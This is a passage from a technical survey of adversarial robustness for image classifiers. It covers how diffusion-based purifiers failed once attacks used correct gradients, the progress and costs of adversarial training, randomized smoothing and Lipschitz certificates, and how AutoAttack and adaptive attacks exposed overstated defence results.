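| Kang and colleagues | one purification is right | 46.88% | 28.13–32.81% |
| Kassis and colleagues | the majority vote is right | 39.45% | 29.69–32.81% |
| Kassis and colleagues | every purification is right | 17.19% | 12.11–21.09% |

Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, purifying each CIFAR-10 image ten times and each ImageNet image eight times. The last row is the harshest test because a single failed run counts against the defence. Clean images still seldom failed it, and on CIFAR-10, 89.06 per cent passed all ten purifications.

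DiffAttack's special loss no longer helped once the gradients were correct. On CIFAR-10 it gave the same majority-vote accuracy as a standard attack. On one ImageNet classifier it did worse, leaving accuracy at 42.21 per cent, compared with 32.81 per cent for the standard attack. Faulty gradients had been the main obstacle to breaking DiffPure, and no specially designed attack was needed.

Kassis and colleagues also dispute Nie and colleagues' expectation that purification with a diffusion model would remove the perturbation and return an image close to natural ones. The diffusion model is itself a neural network and has its own adversarial inputs. An attack on the whole pipeline can steer the denoising until it produces an image that the classifier gets wrong. Kassis and colleagues expect the same weakness in purifiers for video and speech.

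### Low-frequency changes

DiffPure with a majority vote still kept some accuracy under L∞ attacks. Such attacks change neighbouring pixels independently, and the added noise easily hides changes of that kind. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that makes smoother changes over larger areas. It gives every pixel its own small filter, which mixes the pixel with its neighbours, and adjusts the filters together with a direct perturbation to minimise

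ℓ(x′) + c · max( LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0 ),

where ℓ is lower when the purified image is more likely to get a wrong label. LPIPS is a perceptual distance, which compares how a neural network responds to two images. The second term is zero until the distance exceeds 0.05, a limit that Kassis and colleagues took from earlier work.

Even with majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0.00 per cent with all three classifiers on ImageNet, and to 2.73 and 3.13 per cent with two classifiers on CIFAR-10. Using an adversarially trained classifier did not help (0.78 per cent on CIFAR-10). In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) also ran the attack on CIFAR-10 and report 0.0 per cent accuracy for both a version of DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in one step.

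The attack has no L∞ limit and can change some pixels by much more than 8/255, so these results do not belong in the table above and don't refute a claim about L∞ robustness. But Nie and colleagues presented DiffPure as a defence against unseen kinds of attack, and reported 55.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. The low-frequency attack is a fair test of that broader claim, provided people can't see the difference at a distance of 0.05.

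An attacker may not need to know which purifier is in place. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations against one diffusion purifier and tested the perturbed images on others, including simple filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion models. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average. Keeping the purifier secret therefore offered little protection by itself, although the attacker did know the classifier, which was the same throughout.

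### Compression that fills in detail

Lossy compression discards fine detail, which may include the perturbation. JPEG is a weak defence, but some newer neural compressors also generate plausible detail to replace what they discard. Such a compressor may lose the exact texture of a tree's leaves and generate new leaves that look real. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found in *Keep It Real* that this realism makes attacks considerably harder. The table shows a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet under the strongest of their adaptive attacks for each type of compressor (only PGD for MRIC).

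| Compressor | L∞ 4/255 | L∞ 8/255 | L∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |

CRDR and MRIC each have a setting for realism, so more and less realistic output from the same compressor can be compared with little else changed. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic images stay close to what the classifier saw in training, and that the detail the compressor invents obscures the perturbation. They tried BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compressor, as well as attacks on the compressor alone, and concluded that gradient masking doesn't explain the result. Accuracy also falls steadily towards zero as the attack budget grows, as it should when an attack is working.

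The history of DiffPure is a reason for caution. Räber and colleagues ran PGD for only ten steps by default, although they also built stronger attacks for particular compressors and still found the realistic compressors harder to break. The team ran these tests itself, and Räber had defended compression in an earlier paper. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested only one compressor, JPEG, so their transfer results don't settle the question either.

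### Purifiers that optimise the image

Some recent purifiers run an optimisation loop on each input. CLIPure does this for CLIP, the public model that matches pictures with text. It repeatedly adjusts CLIP's internal representation of the image to make it look more like that of a natural image. If z is the current version, L the purifier's own loss and η the step size, one update and its derivative are

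z′ = z − η∇L(z) and ∂z′/∂z = I − η∇²L(z).

The second derivative, ∇²L, describes how the purifier's correction changes when the attacker changes the input. PyTorch, a software library, drops this term by default, so the attack treats the correction as a constant. In one dimension, if η∇²L is 1.5, the true slope is −0.5, but the attacker computes +1 and moves in the wrong direction. Averaging over random runs can't fix this, because every run contains the same error.

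Two versions of CLIPure had reported accuracies of 91.1 and 88.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing term, accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent for both versions. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the error is specific and easy for others to check.

MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, had the same fault. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67 per cent at the same L∞ budget. An attack by Kassis and colleagues that included the second derivatives reduced this to 25.78 per cent when the prediction was a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.73 per cent when every purification had to be classified correctly.

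TARO, Wesego and Rooshenas's own purifier, compares two denoised versions of the image. The coarse version, u_c, comes from adding and removing a lot of noise, which suppresses the perturbation but loses detail. The fine version, u_f, comes from a smaller amount of noise and keeps more of both. TARO moves the image towards

u = u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

and repeats the process. With γ = 1.5, which worked best under L∞, a pixel that is 0.40 in the coarse version and 0.50 in the fine one gets a target of 0.55. The target overshoots the fine version in order to restore detail that the coarse one has lost.

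Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. In their main test, PGD approximated the gradient through the loop with a single step. The table compares this test with AutoAttack using the gradient of the full loop. The second version of TARO adds a model trained on adversarial perturbations.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy in the main test | PGD, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, full gradient |
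|---|---|---|---|
| TARO | 93.41% | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO with perturbation model | 92.61% | 86.91% | 87.50% |

Plain TARO's accuracy fell by 17 points when the attack used the better gradient. The full-gradient test used only 128 images, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 71.09 figure runs from roughly 62 to 79. The second version did not lose accuracy, and it kept 90.10 per cent on CIFAR-10 under the low-frequency attack, in three trials of 64 images. This is far better than DiffPure's result, but it depends partly on a model trained on known attacks, and a new attack might produce perturbations that the model doesn't recognise.

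These figures for TARO come from its developers, whereas other teams have re-tested DiffPure, MimicDiffusion and CLIPure. The developers' strictest L∞ test relied on AutoAttack. In Lee and Kim's comparison, DiffPure was 17 points more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD with averaging. Running that version of PGD on TARO with the full gradient and more images would be a harder test.

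## Adversarial training and certified defences: what has held up and what it costs

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself instead of inspecting or cleaning its inputs. The defender attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Training then minimises the loss under the worst perturbations within the budget, not the loss on natural examples:

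min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the defender approximates it, usually with PGD.

### One training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use settings that are typical of recent work on CIFAR-10. A training step goes as follows:

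1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images.
2. Start each image from a random perturbation within 8/255 and run ten PGD steps of size 2/255, with the network's parameters fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
4. Move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and discard the attacked images.

Training then computes a new attack for the next batch, using the updated network. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel across its full permitted range. Most recent work also uses the TRADES loss, which balances clean and robust accuracy. It adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions.

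A linear model with two inputs shows what such a step changes. Its score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 1, and it is right when s is above zero. The inputs are measured from their average, so they can be negative. One example has the inputs (0.60, 0.05), and the attacker's budget is 0.10 per input. An ordinary training step with a learning rate of 1 raises the weights to 1.21 and 1.02, because both inputs are positive. In adversarial training, the attacker first lowers the inputs to (0.50, −0.05). The same step then raises the first weight to 1.19 but lowers the second to 0.98. The second input is so small that the attacker can change its sign, and over many steps the model learns to ignore it. This makes the model more robust but loses some information that would have helped on clean images.

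### Why adversarial training held up

An adversarially trained network is an ordinary network with different weights. It has no rounding, random step or long loop to disrupt the gradient, so an attacker can run PGD on it as usual. The training also corrects errors near the training images instead of hiding them.

Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8 per cent accuracy under PGD for their CIFAR-10 network in 2017. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, lists it at 44.04 per cent, so stronger attacks since 2017 have lowered the figure by less than two points. Four other defences on the leaderboard, from 2019 and 2020, have accuracies of 89 to 94 per cent on unaltered images but 0 to 1.35 per cent under attack.

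The attack used in training has to be strong. Training with a single gradient step takes much less computation, but it can suddenly fail, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to withstand the single-step attack by distorting its gradient, a form of gradient masking produced by the training itself, and its accuracy under PGD collapses.

### The present record

The usual test is CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows how adversarial training has improved. The two numbers in the name of a WideResNet, a common type of image network, are its depth in layers and its width.

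| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-34-10, later training methods | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

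Much of the progress came from synthetic images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarially trained networks overfit them badly. Their robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the training loss is still decreasing. Diffusion models can generate as many extra images as the defender has the compute to train on.

*VanillaBench*, a survey from July 2026 (Bunzel, 2026), gives a higher record, naming a model with 93.6 per cent clean and 75.28 per cent robust accuracy as the most robust on CIFAR-10. The model combines the WideResNet-94-16 from the last row with MeanSparse, an operator that flattens small variations in the network's internal features around their mean. But the 75.28 per cent comes from AutoAttack alone, and RobustBench also gives the result of a stronger attack, APGD combined with BPDA. It has such results for three MeanSparse models, one of them on its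 list for CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes.

| Original network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under the stronger attack, each model with MeanSparse was slightly less accurate than the original network had been without it. The apparent gain was probably gradient masking. The highest accuracy under attack that has held up on CIFAR-10 is 73.71 per cent.

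No newer adversarially trained model seems to have beaten this by December 2026, but one comes close and has better clean accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 95.13 per cent clean and 72.03 per cent robust accuracy, using 50 million synthetic images. The method also trains the classifier to represent an attacked image in a similar way to a diffusion model. This addition raised robust accuracy by only 0.7 points over the same network trained without it. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model, so its speed is unchanged. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the best network scored 76.30 per cent on clean images and 56.42 per cent under AutoAttack.

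Purifiers such as TARO have scored higher on CIFAR-10, but mostly in their developers' own tests. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when classifying an image, because adaptive attacks often break them.

### What it costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate a model can be without adversarial training. Bunzel calculated the difference in accuracy for all 186 robust models then on the leaderboard, using several baselines. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. The "best" and "median" baselines come from a public ranking of ordinary classifiers. The second-to-last column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, and the last column includes only exact matches.

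| Test | Models | Best | Median | Same or similar architecture | Exact match only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The best baseline shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust model over the most accurate one available. It overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the top ordinary classifiers also have better architectures and sometimes far more training data. The architecture baselines isolate that effect better, but about half of the matches are approximate. For example, the survey compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8 because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the larger network.

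The averages also include many old or unusual models. The largest loss on CIFAR-10, 54.8 points, came from a small network built for certification. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were only 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, but the gap was 13.1 points on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. Some comparisons probably understate the loss. For example, the WideResNet-28-10 trained on 20 million synthetic images is 3.6 points below its ordinary counterpart, which was trained without those images and might have done better with them.

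Some users only need a model's predictions to stay stable under random changes, not deliberate attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models, including methods designed only for random changes. Those methods gave better clean accuracy than adversarial training but much less protection against attacks. Adversarial training usually performed best under both random changes and attacks.

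### Scaling up, and the images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether larger networks and more data could solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

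Judging by the formula, earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters then reached 71.59 per cent, using the same amount of training computation with which an earlier network of 267 million parameters had reached 70.69 per cent. A larger training run produced the 73.71 per cent record.

But the same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent, even with perfect synthetic images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record run used. The exact number means little because it is extrapolated very far from one type of network on one small dataset, but it does suggest that simply scaling up present methods is impractical.

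To see why accuracy might level off, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record-setting network had misclassified. The people classified about 64 per cent of these correctly on average, much lower than their accuracy on the clean versions. If they classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

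The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one highly confident rater, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of those, most raters made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49 per cent.

Three raters from the research team are too few to establish a human limit, and the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Still, the ratings are stronger evidence than Fort's two pictures that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see, and that effect may explain much of the predicted ceiling.

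### Other norms and larger budgets

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, as retrained malware detectors also showed. The WideResNet-70-16 in the first table, trained for L∞, keeps 70.69 per cent accuracy when every pixel value may change by up to 8/255, which allows an L2 length of up to 1.74. But Huang and colleagues report that the network keeps only 69.78 per cent even with an L2 budget of only 0.5, because the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels.

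L∞ results also predict L2 results poorly. Two of their ImageNet networks scored 56.42 and 55.53 per cent under L∞ attacks. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 2, the first scored 47.64 per cent and the second 55.81.

Accuracy under attack falls as the perturbation budget grows, even within one norm. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step PGD. Accuracy was 46.95 per cent at 8/255, 33.30 at 12/255, 22.29 at 16/255 and 11.48 at 32/255, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

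### The cost of training

Each adversarial training step runs the network forwards and backwards many times to compute the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much compute as ordinary training, not counting the extra compute for larger networks and synthetic images.

Single-step training avoids most of this extra computation if the defender can prevent catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a single-step method that collapsed in about half of its runs, and a safeguard that prevented this in all four runs on CIFAR-10. With the safeguard, a ResNet-18 kept 50.44 per cent accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255, compared with 50.51 per cent for multi-step training. Both figures are far below the record, and the saving may be harder to achieve at larger perturbation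 budgets. In the 2025 experiments on CIFAR-100, one single-step method nearly matched PGD training at 8/255 but fell to 0 per cent at 32/255.

### Randomized smoothing

All the accuracies so far are upper bounds on robust accuracy. A certified defence gives a lower bound by proving, image by image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label.

Randomized smoothing can do this for almost any classifier f. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier as

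g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c, where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Every pixel value receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability of the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed label. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

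The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced p. Its boundary is a flat plane, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. A move of length r lowers the label's probability to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. For any other classifier with the same p, the probability falls no faster. The proof needs no assumption about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size.

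With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified L2 radius is about 0.58. Changing every channel of every pixel in a CIFAR image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of 1.74, about three times that radius. The certificate therefore covers all L∞ perturbations only up to about 2.7/255.

More noise gives a larger possible radius but makes the images harder to classify. With σ = 1, a probability p of 0.96 would certify a radius of 1.74, but noise of that size hides most of a picture whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The defender also has to estimate p by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, this shows only that p is at least 0.99993, at a 0.1 per cent risk of error. That limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Certifying one image this way takes 100,000 runs of the network.

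Since the classifier has to recognise noisy images, recent work puts a diffusion model in front of it to remove the noise. This resembles DiffPure, but the proof covers the denoiser and the classifier together. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model estimates the added noise inaccurately, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to handle these errors gave the best certified L2 results at the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tried several rounds of denoising and voting on ImageNet. Going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

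### Certificates without sampling

Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than K · r. If a classifier with two labels decides by the sign of a score f(x), no perturbation shorter than

|f(x)| / K

can bring the score to zero and change the label. With more than two labels, the defender computes such a radius for each rival label and takes the smallest. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, the certificate costs only one forward pass.

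Finding a small enough K is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but usually one that is far too large. With 20 layers at 1.5 each, the product is about 3,300, and a score of 0.6 certifies a radius of only 0.0002. Designers therefore build networks from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of any change, so that K is 1 and the same score certifies a radius of 0.6.

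In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) made such networks much larger. Their training updates keep the matrices orthogonal, and they replace convolutions with simple shifts of the features. The table compares their largest CIFAR-10 model with BRONet, a leading model from 2025. Both models were also trained on synthetic images. An image counts towards a model's score only if the model labels it correctly and certifies that label.

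| CIFAR-10 model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, L2 0.14 | Certified, L2 0.28 | Certified, L2 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The larger model gained more in clean accuracy than in certified accuracy. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters certified 22.4 per cent of images at an L2 budget of 1, compared with 14.2 per cent for an earlier, much smaller model. At a budget of 0.14, the LipNeXt model certified 41.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 3 points over earlier work, but a BRONet trained with synthetic images had already reached 40.7 per cent.

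These budgets are small. On a 224-by-224 colour image, a perturbation with an L2 length of 1, spread evenly over all the values, changes each by less than one brightness step. Proofs at the usual L∞ budget are possible but reduce accuracy much more. RobustBench lists one certified network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which computes the range of values that each layer can produce under any permitted perturbation. Its clean accuracy is 44.73 per cent and its provable robust accuracy is 32.24 per cent. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 32.64 per cent, so its true robust accuracy is at most 0.4 points above the proven figure.

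### True certificates for wrong labels

A certificate guarantees that nearby images get the same label, but not that the label is right. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploit this with the Shadow Attack. It makes a change much larger than the certified radius but smooth enough to look natural, such as a soft shadow across the picture. For a chosen wrong label ȳ, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

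−L(θ, x + δ, ȳ) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ).

C penalises an overall shift in colour, TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changing the red, green and blue values by different amounts. The three λ set the weight of each penalty. Against randomized smoothing, the attacker averages the loss L over hundreds of noisy copies of the image, so that nearly all of them get the wrong label.

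In one example, the attack altered a picture of a black swan so that the smoothed classifier labelled it "hook", with a large certified radius. The certificate was correct, since every image within that radius of the altered picture also got the label "hook". The original picture lay outside the radius, so the certificate did not cover it.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. With σ = 0.25, the false certificates had an average radius of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for natural images, so rejecting small radii would not have filtered them out. On ImageNet with σ = 1, the average was 0.64 for attacked images and 1.04 for natural ones. A minimum radius would stop some of these attacks but also reject many natural images, whose radii vary widely.

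## How defences are tested and why weak tests pass

A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It may have failed because there is no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or because it took too few steps, used an ineffective loss function or had a bug. The reported accuracy is the same in each case. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack works but can only list attacks that failed.

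### Counting the worst attack for each image

Suppose a model labels ten images correctly and a tester runs three attacks on it.

| Attack | Images it fools | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 60% |
| All three together | 1 to 8 | 20% |

An image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The tester should report

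mean over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ] = 20%

and not the result of the best single attack, which is

min over a of [ mean over x of c(a, x) ] = 60%.

Combining attacks lowers accuracy more when they fool different images. If three attacks each fool four images in ten, accuracy under all three is 60 per cent when they fool the same four, about 22 per cent (0.6³) when they succeed independently, and zero when they overlap as little as possible. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the strongest attack alone often does nearly as well as the combination. They also warn against running several nearly identical attacks, which tend to fail on the same images.

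### AutoAttack and its re-test of published models

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which scores each image in this way and leaves the tester no settings to choose. It combines four attacks:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
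- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Very large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as in defensive distillation, and they also inflate the Carlini-Wagner margin. The new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides their size out. In its simplest form it is

DLR = −(Zᵧ − max over i ≠ y of Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎),

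where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true label has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change it.

The table shows three of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein attacked. The first is from Atzmon and colleagues and the second from Wang and Zhang, both published in 2019. The third uses k-WTA, a 2020 defence. The budget is either 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal.

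| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| k-WTA | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the first model, the cross-entropy attack barely worked because nearly every entry of its gradient was zero. On k-WTA, FAB never fooled the model, and Square Attack did better than all three gradient attacks. No single attack was reliable on all three models.

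Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without randomness and found that 48 had lower accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The remaining model's accuracy was 0.03 points above the published figure, which its developers had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD. All nine randomised models also had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

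### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020 most developers knew that they had to attack their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Although ten of the defences came with an adaptive attack, Tramèr and colleagues used well-known techniques to reduce the robustness of all thirteen below the claimed level. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results.

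One of these defences trains an ensemble of networks to disagree about the less likely labels, so that one perturbation shouldn't fool them all. Its developers reported 48 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.01. Several of their results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble's accuracy was 30.4 per cent, against 27.8 per cent for an adversarially trained network, which would be surprising for a defence that never trains on attacks. PGD also did worse than the same attack without its random start.

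The developers had run the attack for only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. A pixel could move by the full budget only if every step went in the same direction, so the attack could not make up for a step in the wrong direction. Tramèr and colleagues used the same loss function with a better search.

| Successive change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Developers' settings | 48% |
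| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a heavily perturbed image that the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. The developers had also run several attacks, but three were close variants of PGD and shared its weakness.

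The second case is k-WTA, short for "k winners take all". Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values (a tenth of them in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, which makes the output jump. The developers intended this because it makes the gradient useless. They reported 50.0 per cent accuracy at 8/255 for a network that combined k-WTA with adversarial training, and supported the claim with transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest black-box test.

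Tramèr and colleagues first ran 400 steps of PGD and saw the loss swing up and down without a trend. They then plotted the gap between the true label's logit and the highest other logit as they moved the image in a random direction, and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1 per cent. Because a gradient describes only the stretch it was computed on, their final attack averaged over 20,000 random perturbations around the image at each step to smooth out the jumps. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.16 per cent. The same kind of network keeps over 40 per cent accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding k-WTA had removed the protection. The attack used in training had probably been too weak to find the worst perturbations.

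The detector in *The Odds Are Odd* shows how an adaptive attack can still fail. It adds random noise to the input and raises an alarm if the predicted label's lead over another label shrinks too much. Suppose noise reduces a natural image's lead from 6 to 5, a drop of 1. PGD pushes the wrong label's lead as high as it can, perhaps to 30, and noise might reduce that to 12, a drop of 18. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary with a lead of, say, 0.5, which noise might reduce to −4, a drop of 4.5. Both drops are much larger than the natural image's and set off the alarm.

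The developers had tried PGD averaged over the noise. This makes the wrong label survive noise better but leaves its lead abnormally high. Tramèr and colleagues instead gave the attacked image the logits of an ordinary one. They picked a natural image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖₂².

Attacking with the new loss fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17 per cent of the attacked images. When the attack also averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught none. The detector's developers had reported that it caught 71.4 per cent at the same budget of 8/255.

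Some of the thirteen defences kept part of their robustness. One uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. Its developers had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors together, although an attacker needs to fool only one. Attacking one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30 to 11 per cent for one version and from 55 to 37 per cent for another, with 5 per cent false alarms in both cases. Doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The accuracy of another defence, which blends the input with random other images, fell from about 57 to 43.9 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for its underlying network without blending.

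### Nine defences that adapt to each input

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative process on each input before classifying it. They also measured the accuracy of the underlying network alone, which shows how much the extra computation contributes. All results are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, except where the table gives another.

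| What the defence does to each input | Developers' figure | Re-test | Network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the network's internal values (budget 2/255) | about 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raises the loss for all labels at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Makes the classifier more confident in its own answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
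| Makes the predictions for two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Adjusts the image in a single gradient step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Makes the image look less suspicious to a detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure learned from natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

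Four of the defences made an already robust network slightly worse. The last one added considerable robustness to an undefended network, but much less than adversarial training does, and it took 176 times as long to run.

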